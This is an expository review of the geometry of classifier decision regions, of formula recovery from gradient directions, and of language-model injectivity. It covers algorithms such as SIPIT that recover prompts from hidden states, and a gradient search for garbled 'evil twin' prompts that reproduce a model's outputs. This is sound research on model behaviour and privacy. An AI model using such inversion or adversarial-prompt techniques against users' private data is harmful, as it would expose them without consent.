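The procedure filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 in the random ones. It ran out of rounds on the other 643, which may or may not surround a hole. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the adjustment removes the differences between logits that had made one class win everywhere. The remaining differences may be small and the labels easy to flip. The number of patches also didn't fall steadily during training, as it should have if training steadily simplified the regions. In the first trained network, the median number of patches was 25,942 after one pass through the data, 6,483 after three and 15,987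 after thirty, although accuracy rose throughout.

### A known hole and the limit of resolution

A procedure that fills every loop it is given is useful only if it fails on loops that no surface can fill, so Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a known hole. Two coordinates had to lie in a ring, and the other 3,070 could take any value. One loop ran around the hole and another stayed to one side of it.

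With a hole of radius 12 grey levels, the procedure accepted the second loop at once, with a single patch. For the loop around the hole, it reached the limit of 14 rounds with 14,732 patches unresolved, as it should. The researchers then shrank the hole:

| Radius of the hole (grey levels) | Loop around the hole | Unresolved patches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | unresolved | 14,732 |
| 4 | unresolved | 1,456 |
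| 1 | unresolved | 96 |
| 0.5 | unresolved | 24 |
| 0.25 | filled by mistake | 0 |
| 0.1 | filled by mistake | 0 |
| 0.05 | filled by mistake | 0 |

The procedure makes these mistakes because it accepts small patches after checking only their corners. A patch half a grey level across can cover a smaller hole even when all four corners lie outside the hole. This distance is an average over the whole image, so two photographs with 150,528 values each can be half a grey level apart when they differ in only one value, by 194 of the 255 steps. A missed hole could therefore involve a very visible change to a few pixels.

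A closer check of two finished Swin-T surfaces found the wrong label at six of 8,450 sample points, all in patches that had been accepted because they were small enough. An accepted surface can therefore leave the region. This doesn't show that the region has a hole, since a slightly different surface might avoid those points. A smaller size limit would make the test stricter but would require many more patches. On 112 loops, reducing the limit from 1 grey level to an eighth of one multiplied the average number of patches by 36.

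No finite sample of points can prove that the surface between them has the right label everywhere. The ImageNet test also used only one loop for each region, and a loop reveals a hole only if it goes around the hole. The researchers knew where the hole was in the artificial region and placed a loop around it, but in a real classifier they had to use loops through four photographs, which would surround a hole only by chance. The 6,000 successes make it unlikely that loops of this kind often enclose large holes, but a given region could still have a hole somewhere else. The successes also don't rule out cavities, because detecting a cavity requires a surface that encloses it.

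### Connected regions with a boundary close to every image

These results are compatible with adversarial examples. Even if a tiny change can give almost any photograph a different label, the regions need not be fragmented, because a point is close to a boundary if the boundary is near in just one direction. For example, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the slab of points with |x₁| < 0.01 is connected and has no holes, yet each of its points is within 0.01 of the boundary. Two regions can also be close to each other everywhere while each is in one piece, like the cake and the cream in a Swiss roll.

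Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest why paths between photographs avoid the nearby boundary. In two small CIFAR-10 networks, they found that the boundary near an image was almost flat in most directions and curved noticeably in only a few, which were largely the same for different images. They then measured how much of various changes to an image lay in the 200 most curved directions. For one of the networks, LeNet, the part of an adversarial change in these directions was 64 per cent as long as the whole change, compared with 25 per cent for random noise and 10 per cent for the difference between two images. Going from one photograph to another therefore involves little movement in the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

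The same sensitivity may have helped to fill the loops. In the three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün reconstructed in detail, no repair moved a point by more than about 0.05 grey levels from the average of its neighbours, so blends with the wrong label were very close to images with the right one. The repair step is itself a small targeted attack. Repairs would have to be larger for a network that resists such attacks, so adversarially trained classifiers would be a harder test of whether regions are simply connected.

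Connectedness also doesn't determine how crumpled a boundary is. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure this by the boundary's size, which is length in two dimensions, area in three and (d − 1)-dimensional volume in d dimensions. They sample random points near the training images and count how many lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. For small ε, the share of points this close is roughly proportional to the boundary's size. For example, in a square of side 1, about 2 per cent of the square lies within 0.01 of a straight boundary of length 1, and about 6 per cent lies within 0.01 of a winding boundary of length 3.

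Burfitt and colleagues test whether a point is within ε of the decision boundary by checking whether a single gradient step of size ε changes its label. The step can fail to change the label even when the boundary is that close, so the method tends to miss some points near the boundary.

The researchers trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. For convolutional networks, test accuracy was best at or near the dropout rate that gave the smallest boundary volume around the training images. The paper's abstract calls boundary volume "inversely proportional" to accuracy, which is too strong. The volume measured around points on the boundary between classes generally grew with the dropout rate, even while accuracy was still improving. In fully connected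 networks, the pattern differed between datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the boundary volume around the training images kept shrinking as dropout increased past the rate that gave the best accuracy.

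## Recovering a classifier's formula from its level sets

A decision boundary is only one level set of a classifier's output. Even all the level sets together don't determine the output, because they show which inputs share a value but not what that value is. What they do determine is easiest to see in functions with few inputs.

There are 5⁵ = 3,125 functions from the numbers 1 to 5 to the same five numbers. If we can rename the outputs, two functions count as the same whenever they group the inputs into the same level sets, which leaves 52 possibilities. If we can also rename the inputs, only the sizes of the level sets matter, which leaves 7 possibilities, one for each way of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. Renaming can turn a function with level sets of sizes 3 and 2 into any other function with those sizes, because we can match the level sets of equal size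 and then match their outputs. It can't produce a function with level sets of sizes 4 and 1, even though that function also has two outputs.

With continuous inputs, the sizes of level sets are no longer informative, because a smooth, reversible change of variables can stretch a short interval into the whole number line. But no such change can turn a circle into a line, so the topology of the level sets stays the same. A search for a classifier's formula can use more than topology, because the classifier's inputs are measured quantities with fixed meanings. Only the output may be renamed, as in the case with 52 groupings, so every level set keeps its exact shape.

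### Parallel gradients

Suppose that f = φ(g), where g is a simple quantity and φ is a strictly increasing function that may be very complicated. Then f and g have the same level sets, because φ never gives two different values of g the same output. The chain rule gives

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g.

At each point φ′(g) is a single number, so wherever it is positive, the two gradients point in the same direction. Dividing each by its length then gives the same vector, which doesn't depend on φ. If φ is decreasing, the gradients point in opposite directions.

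For example, let f = sigmoid(3(x₁² + x₂² − 1)). At (1, 2), the gradient of f is about (0.000037, 0.000074), which has the direction (1, 2)/√5. We can compare this with the directions of three candidates for g:

| Candidate | Gradient at (1, 2) | Direction | Squared distance from f's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | (2, 4) | (1, 2)/√5 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1)/√2 | 0.10 |
| x₁x₂ | (2, 1) | (2, 1)/√5 | 0.40 |

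The test needs many points. At (1, 1), for instance, f and all three candidates have the same direction, (1, 1)/√2.

In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) used this idea to find formulas for numerical data. They trained a network to fit the data, then looked for a simple h whose gradient is parallel to the network's. Finding φ is then a problem with one variable, h, instead of many.

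### Wetzel's method for classifiers

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, applies the idea to networks that sort inputs into two classes. He treats all functions φ(g) with an invertible, differentiable φ as one equivalence class, because each of them carries the same information as g. The aim is to find a member of the network's class that a person can read:

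1. Train a network on labelled points. Wetzel used two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.
2. Remove the final sigmoid, which leaves the logit f.
3. Discard the points where the network's probability is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. At the others, compute the gradient of f and scale it to length 1.
4. Search for a formula whose own normalised gradients match. A genetic algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines formulas built from the inputs, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and exponential, with at most 30 symbols in each.

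The search minimises the average squared distance between the two directions. It returns a list of formulas in which the more accurate ones are more complex, and a person has to choose one.

Wetzel tested the method on six artificial datasets of 10,000 points each, with 1 per cent noise. He labelled each point by which side of a known boundary it was on.

| Boundary behind the labels | Formula recovered |
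|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² = 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) = 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ = 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling |
| x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) = 1/5 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) = 1 | x₁x₂ − (x₃ − x₄)² − (x₅ − x₆)² |

Wetzel counts four of these as exact in form and two as very good approximations. The formulas have no thresholds because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its gradient, so one has to fit the threshold afterwards.

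Squaring and rescaling the formula in the second row gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the original, even though the unsquared formula looks wrong. (The paper prints −0.712x₁, but the square matches only if both terms have the same sign.) Squaring is increasing only for positive numbers, so the match holds on just one side of the line 0.712x₁ + x₂ = 0. The gradient of the original function is (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁ + 4x₂). When both inputs are positive, the ratio of its first component to its second always lies between 0.67 and 0.75, so the gradient's direction changes little and a linear function fits it well. The true boundary is also nearly straight there, running from (2.24, 0) to (0, 1.58).

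In the fifth experiment, the right formula was in a part of the list where longer formulas were hardly more accurate than shorter ones, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to choose it.

### One boundary fits many functions

Wetzel describes the last row as a failure to learn the division, and suggests that the search found an approximation, 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x. But the recovered formula has exactly the right decision boundary. Write N for the numerator and D for the denominator. Since D is positive, N/D exceeds 1 exactly when N − D exceeds 0. The gradient of the quotient is

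∇(N/D) = (∇N − (N/D)∇D)/D,

which is parallel to ∇(N − D) wherever N/D = 1. Away from the boundary, the two directions differ.

The quotient and the difference produce the same labels everywhere, so the labels do not favor the quotient. Two-class labels determine only one level set, and the network's other level sets depend on its architecture and training. The network may have learned something closer to the difference, in which case the search succeeded. Testing this would require comparing the formula with the network away from the boundary, not with the formula behind the labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Wetzel calls it a central open question why a network's output should follow the intended quantity far from the boundary.

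A seventh experiment shows why the comparison should be with the network. Wetzel correlated the inputs so that either x₁x₂ or x₃x₄ was enough to classify the data. A genetic search for a formula fitted directly to the labels returned x₁x₂. The network's gradients showed that it had used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and its output correlated strongly with this sum but only weakly with either product. At (1, 2, 1, 2), the gradient of x₁x₂ is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the gradient of the sum is (2, 1, 2, 1). The two rules agree on the data but have different invariance sets, because x₃ and x₄ can take any values without changing x₁x₂.

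The direct search also did worse on the first six datasets, finding a suitable formula for only three. Wetzel suggests this is because the direct search gets information only from points on the wrong side of its current boundary, whereas every point supplies a gradient.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2024) applied the method to networks whose training task constrains every level set. Each network turned an input into a single number and learned to give similar numbers to inputs that belong together, such as the position and velocity of the same particle at two different times. To do this for many particles, a network must compute a quantity that stays constant along each particle's path, such as its energy.

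The search recovered the expected quantity in all twelve experiments. These quantities included the determinant of a 2 by 2 matrix, angular momentum and the spacetime interval of special relativity. For a particle with energy ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1), the search returned v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684). This is almost exactly twice the energy, since 2 exp(x + 1) = exp(x + 1.693).

The perfect score depends partly on knowing the answers, because Patel and Wetzel picked the formula in each list that was closest to the known quantity. They observe that this formula was often at the point where the error fell most steeply. Choosing the formula at that point would be a usable rule for unknown quantities, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right one. When a network had learned only a polynomial approximation, they widened the range of the training data.

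### Equal directions, different values

Wetzel also claims the converse, that if f and g have the same normalised gradients throughout a compact, simply connected region, then f = φ(g) for some invertible φ. This is false when a level set of g has several pieces. In the earlier example, g(x, y) = 1 − (x² − 1)² − y², each level set between the saddle at height 0 and the two peaks at height 1 has two pieces. Let f = g + g² on the upper part of the right-hand peak, where x and g are both positive, and let f = g everywhere else. The two formulas join smoothly at g = 0, and the gradient of g + g² is (1 + 2g)∇g, which has the same direction as ∇g when g is positive. So f and g have the same normalised gradients on any disc containing both peaks. But g is 1 at both peaks, while f is 2 at the right-hand peak and 1 at the left-hand one, so f cannot be a function of g.

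The proof assumes that the ratio of the two gradients depends only on the value of g, but here it also depends on the peak. Parallel gradients keep f constant along any smooth path within a level set of g, but f can still take different values on separate pieces of that set. A classifier could therefore be much more confident about one group of inputs than about another, and a formula whose gradients are parallel to the classifier's wouldn't show the difference.

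Comparing values as well as directions can reveal the difference. Udrescu and colleagues do this for some types of formula. They start at a data point, move to another point where the candidate h has the same value, and check whether the network's output has changed. In the two-peak example, comparing the outputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would be enough to reveal the mismatch.

A smaller gap in the theory is that Wetzel's condition on gradients does not allow for every invertible φ. An invertible φ can have zero slope at a point, as t³ does at t = 0, so if f = (x₁ + x₂)³, the gradient of f is zero along the whole line x₁ + x₂ = 0, although the gradient of x₁ + x₂ is not. The condition also does not allow for a decreasing φ, which reverses the direction of every gradient. Udrescu and colleagues ignore the sign when they compare directions.

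### When the directions say little

With a single input, a normalised gradient can only be 1 or −1. The functions x, x³ + x and eˣ all have a normalised gradient of 1 everywhere, so the method can't distinguish them. This doesn't matter for classification, because any increasing function of the input gives the same labels with the right threshold.

Searches that fit the network's output directly can therefore produce needlessly elaborate formulas. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025) trained a network to predict from one number, b, whether certain coefficients in algebra are zero. A formula search on the network's output then returned

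[cos(√(cos(sin(log(b²))²)) + cos(log b))]³,

which is about 83 per cent accurate when cut off at one half. Its boundary lies around b = 80, so comparing b with 80 may do just as well.

*Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (2025) fitted a formula to a network that recognises monotone matrices, whose inverses have no negative entries. The search had 73 features to choose from but used only the size of the determinant, |c₀|:

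0.9720 + 0.0331/(1.5541 − |c₀|).

The paper classifies a matrix as monotone when the fitted formula is positive, and mistakenly reduces this condition to |c₀| below about 1.59. The formula is negative only when |c₀| lies between 1.554 and 1.588, and it is about 0.90 at |c₀| = 2. Working out the formula's level set would have shown that it doesn't give the paper's rule.

Gradients are also unreliable where the output is saturated. In the sigmoid example, the number inside the sigmoid is 21 at the point (2, 2), so the sigmoid rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the computed gradient is zero, which has no direction. Removing the sigmoid gives the gradient (12, 12). But training hardly adjusts a network at points it already classifies with near certainty, which is a reason to discard those points, as Wetzel does. The gradients of ReLU networks also jump wherever a unit switches, so Wetzel recommends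 ELU units, which replace the flat part of ReLU with eᶻ − 1 and have no kink.

### Inputs too large for a short formula

A formula with 30 symbols can contain at most 15 inputs, because combining 15 inputs takes 14 two-input operations. Such a formula would have to ignore at least 769 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. Allowing longer formulas would make the search much harder, and nobody could read the result.

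Formula search can fail even with a few inputs. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) tried to recover rules for classifying polynomials by their roots. Within a fixed budget, the formula search did poorly on anything beyond quadratics, while neural networks reached at least 84 per cent accuracy. Yet the discriminant of a cubic, which determines how many real roots it has, is a known formula with only five terms.

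One way around the problem is to look for a formula that uses a few meaningful quantities instead of the raw inputs. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) does this for a classifier of particle jets, using quantities that physicists already measure. *SymTorch* (2026) fits formulas to separate components of a network and has recovered known force laws from networks trained on physical systems.

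In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) build the meaningful quantities into the classifier. Its inputs are snapshots of a grid of atoms, each measured as +1 or −1. The network computes averages over small patterns of neighbouring atoms, and a penalty during training suppresses unnecessary patterns. On an 8 by 8 grid, only the average m of all the atoms remained, and the decision boundary was m = 0.387. Since the logit depends only on m, all snapshots with the same m lie in one level set. On a second dataset, the network needed three quantities, and a quadratic formula in averages over the atoms reproduced 98.3 per cent of the network's classifications.

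For the 8 by 8 grid, Cybiński and colleagues also searched for formulas that reproduce the whole logit, and so recover φ as well as the boundary. Several candidates classified the snapshots almost equally well, but the share of the logit's variance they explained ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. On artificial grids with nearly all atoms aligned, the range was 56 to 85 per cent. The formula for the boundary matched the network's label on every artificial grid they tried, and they conclude that it generalises better.

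This was an easy test of the boundary, at least on two of the three kinds of grid. After four atoms are flipped, the average has an absolute value of 0.875 in a fully aligned grid and at most 0.125 in a perfectly alternating one. Both are far from 0.387, so even a rather inaccurate threshold would have passed. Grids with averages close to 0.387 but unfamiliar arrangements of atoms would be a harder test.

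## Language models: distinct prompts with the same prediction

Text is discrete, like a grid of atoms that each measure +1 or −1. A language model takes a prompt, a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is therefore a classifier whose labels are next tokens. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that researchers still use because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens.

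Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they don't form a smooth surface, and the output has no derivative with respect to the prompt and no null directions. The smallest possible edit replaces one token with another. There are 50,256 possible replacements for each token, so a ten-token prompt has 10 × 50,256 = 502,560 neighbours. Benfenati and colleagues moved through the space of embeddings instead, but almost none of the points there correspond to a token.

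Because prompts are discrete, we should also expect fewer of them to share an output. An MNIST classifier maps 784 continuous numbers to ten logits, so whole families of images must produce the same logits. A language model instead maps a finite set of prompts into a continuous space. The smallest GPT-2 computes next-token probabilities from a state of 768 numbers at the prompt's last token. Finitely many prompts can each have a different state in this 768-dimensional space.

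### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for almost all parameter settings no two prompts have the same last-token state. A function with this property, that different inputs always give different outputs, is injective. The proof holds two prompts s and s′ fixed and asks at which parameters θ (the network's coefficients) their states r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ) collide:

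1. Every component of the model is analytic, which means that a power series describes it near each point. The squared distance between the two states, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², is therefore an analytic function of the parameters.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve in the plane.
3. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting that separates the two prompts. If they differ in length or in their last token, let the layers add nothing, so that the state is just the last token's embedding plus a code for its position. If they differ only earlier, let one attention head (a part that carries information between positions) copy the first differing token to the last position.
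4. There are finitely many prompts and so finitely many pairs. Finitely many sets without volume have no volume together, so almost every setting separates all prompts at once.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and maps two prompts to the states θ and θ². These states are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a θ drawn from a continuous distribution takes either value with probability zero. If the states were instead ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ), which are not analytic, they would be equal for every negative θ.

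Training could in principle move the parameters to values where two prompts collide. With a loss of θ²/2 and a step size of 1, gradient descent sends every θ to 0 in one step, and the two prompts in the example collide there. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for transformers with the usual cross-entropy loss and step sizes between 0 and 1, training has probability zero of producing a collision after any finite number of steps. This is because a step cannot turn a region of parameter space that has volume into a set with zero volume.

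The assumption about analytic components is realistic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models and model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use analytic activation functions. But the theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, which is unrealistic. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer but notes that it doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training. A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and a finite set has measure zero, so every model anyone has ever run could be an exception to the theorem. Evidence about real models therefore has to come from tests.

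### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs in several models. They counted two states as colliding if all their numbers agreed to within about one part in 100,000, and found no such pair. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.62. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly near-identical pieces of text or code, one of which ended in extra line breaks.

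A random sample can miss rare collisions, so they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This produced 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. (The paper gives this number for each model, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary yields only about 13 billion pairs if one counts them the same way.)

Storing the weights in 4 bits caused no collisions either. The smallest distances were 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as at full precision, although this may only mean that the states had grown. Rounding the states is a harsher test. Von Strauss tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

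A simple bound explains when rounding is safe. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each of a state's d numbers by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole state by at most δ√d/2. Two states at a distance m therefore stay distinct if

δ < m/√d.

For Llama's 4,096 numbers and a distance of 0.62, δ must be below about 0.01. Four bits provide only 16 levels for a layer's whole range, and a single extreme value can widen that range so much that most other numbers round to zero. Together, 4,096 four-bit numbers can take 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ values, so a shortage of possible values does not explain the collisions.

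### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own state, the state determines the prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the prompt from the states at all positions. In GPT-2 and similar models, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can work from left to right. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, then does the same for each later position.

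For a prompt of 20 tokens, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, instead of 50,257²⁰. To find the right token sooner, SIPIT treats the unknown embedding as a continuous variable, uses gradient descent to bring the resulting state closer to the target, and tries the tokens with the nearest embeddings first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's states in an average of 28 seconds, compared with 3,890 seconds for trying tokens in random order.

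Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, let the gradient search finish before they choose a token. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer states. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5 per cent. They attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84 per cent. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token, while their two settings took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds.

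Most of Słowikowski and Majewski's failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, so the search settled near the wrong embedding. These failures are not evidence that different prompts share a state. After a wrong choice, the mismatch with the target states grew by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the prompt. They propose using this growth to detect errors without knowing the original text.

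The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for identifying it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a decoder on 500,000 GPT-2 prompts and a single state from each. It recovered no test prompt exactly and predicted 7.8 per cent of the tokens correctly. A decoder that received the states at all positions recovered 94 per cent of 32-token prompts exactly. As with a failed probe, the first decoder's failure does not show that the information is missing.

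### Many prompts for each predicted token

The argument for injectivity extends to the next-token probabilities, because they are analytic in the parameters too. In exact arithmetic, the invariance set of a prompt therefore almost always contains only that prompt, whether the output is the state, the logits or the probabilities. But many prompts share the same predicted token. GPT-2 has 50,257¹⁰ possible ten-token prompts, or about 10⁴⁷, and only 50,257 labels, so an average of about 2 × 10⁴² prompts share each label. The actual number may vary greatly between labels, and nearly all of these prompts are gibberish.

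The average number of prompts per output falls as the output gets longer. If the model generates m tokens, always picking the most probable next token, the average is 50,257^(10 − m). At m = 10, there are as many possible outputs as prompts, so the counts no longer guarantee that any two prompts share an output.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested more natural prompts by putting 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia in front of the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog", but the last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were all at least 6.2 apart. The 10,000 prompts therefore lie in one decision region but in 10,000 different invariance sets.

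### What finite precision forces

As with the logits of digital images, finite precision forces some prompts to share a state. A state of 768 16-bit numbers has 12,288 bits, so it can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. One GPT-2 token carries log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, and 787 tokens carry slightly more than 12,288. So there are more 787-token prompts than possible states, and at least two of these prompts must share a state. The same calculation applies to Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 numbers per state and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

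| Model and precision | Bits in the last state | Prompt length that forces a collision | Longest prompt accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 16-bit | 12,288 | 787 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 small, 32-bit | 24,576 | 1,574 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit | 65,536 | 3,863 | 131,072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32-bit | 131,072 | 7,725 | 131,072 |

32-bit numbers are enough to avoid forced collisions in GPT-2 but not in Llama, because Llama's context window has grown much more than its state. Collisions are not forced if the states at all positions are taken together, as in SIPIT, because each new token adds thousands of bits of state and takes fewer than 17 bits to identify.

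*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes a more specific way for collisions to arise. The final states of certain pairs of sequences move closer together as the sequences get longer, until the difference is too small for floating-point numbers to represent. The paper reports measurements of this effect in Gemma 7B. Averaging can produce it. Suppose an attention head gives all n positions equal weight, and every token carries the number 1 except for one that carries 0. The average is 1 − 1/n, which bf16 rounds to 1 once n exceeds 512, the same average as for a sequence of all 1s.

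Ordinary prompts show no clear trend of this kind. Von Strauss reports that in Llama 3 and Qwen models, the distance between two prompts' states, divided by the number of tokens that differ, shrinks as prompts get longer. But two randomly chosen prompts differ at most positions, so this ratio would fall with length even if the distances stayed the same. The distances between nearest neighbours hardly changed relative to the size of the states.

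### Prompts with nearly equal output distributions

Since exact matches are so rare, researchers have looked for prompts whose outputs are merely close. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that make a model respond as it does to a normal one. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)

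over answers d that the model generates from the original prompt p*. Here P(d | p) is the probability of the whole answer given the other prompt p. The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability.

For each of 100 prompts, Melamed and colleagues generated 100 answers with the chat model Vicuna-7B. They then searched for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible, swapping one token at a time and using gradients to propose the swaps. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of word fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence from the original prompt of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same answers, guessed the prompt "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a prompt closer to the original than that guess in 92 per cent of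 cases.

The garbled prompts come closer than the readable guesses to reproducing the original prompt's output distribution, but the probabilities of whole answers still differ considerably. A divergence of 4.4 means a typical answer is about e^4.4 ≈ 80 times less probable with the garbled prompt than with the original. For GPT-4's guess, the factor is about 12 million. Each factor is a product over all the tokens of an answer, so the difference at each token is much smaller.

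The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. GPT-4 rated how well each model's responses answered the original prompts, and gave the top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Network metamers, by contrast, were usually unrecognizable to other networks. But many garbled prompts still contain words that hint at the original, such as "stars" or "aerate soil", which may explain much of the transfer.

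In simpler tasks, many prompts can be almost equally good. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) tried every prompt up to a given length on networks that predict sequences of 0s and 1s, and measured the KL divergence between the prompted predictions and a target. Many prompts had almost the same divergence as the best one, close to zero.

### What injectivity leaves open

If a detail of the prompt changes an injective model's state by one part in a million, the states remain distinct, but the prediction will almost never depend on that detail. Sometimes the prediction should not depend on a detail at all. For a coin of unknown bias, the ideal prediction depends only on how many heads and tails have come up, so all 252 sequences of ten flips with five heads should get the same prediction. A transformer with typical parameters gives them 252 slightly different predictions, and training can shrink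 these differences but not eliminate them.

Distinct states therefore don't reveal which differences matter to the prediction. Bell tried to find out by removing parts of the state halfway through the network. In Mistral-7B, removing the 128 directions to which the training loss seemed most sensitive changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.065. Keeping only those directions changed it by 5.29. The experiment mainly shows that Mistral can lose 128 of its 4,096 dimensions with little change to its predictions. It doesn't show that the most sensitive directions have little effect on the prediction, because Bell estimated them from 200 prompts, and on 200 others they accounted for only 7 per cent of the gradient's squared length.

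Bell also added random noise to the states of five models, in 1,536 settings, to see whether it could hide the prompt without changing the prediction. No setting both kept the model's original prediction at least half the time and limited an attacker to picking the right prompt from a list of candidates at most half the time. But the candidates were different passages of text, so the attacker had many differences to go by. Testing whether a model ignores one detail, such as a person's name, requires changing that detail and measuring how much the output distribution changes.
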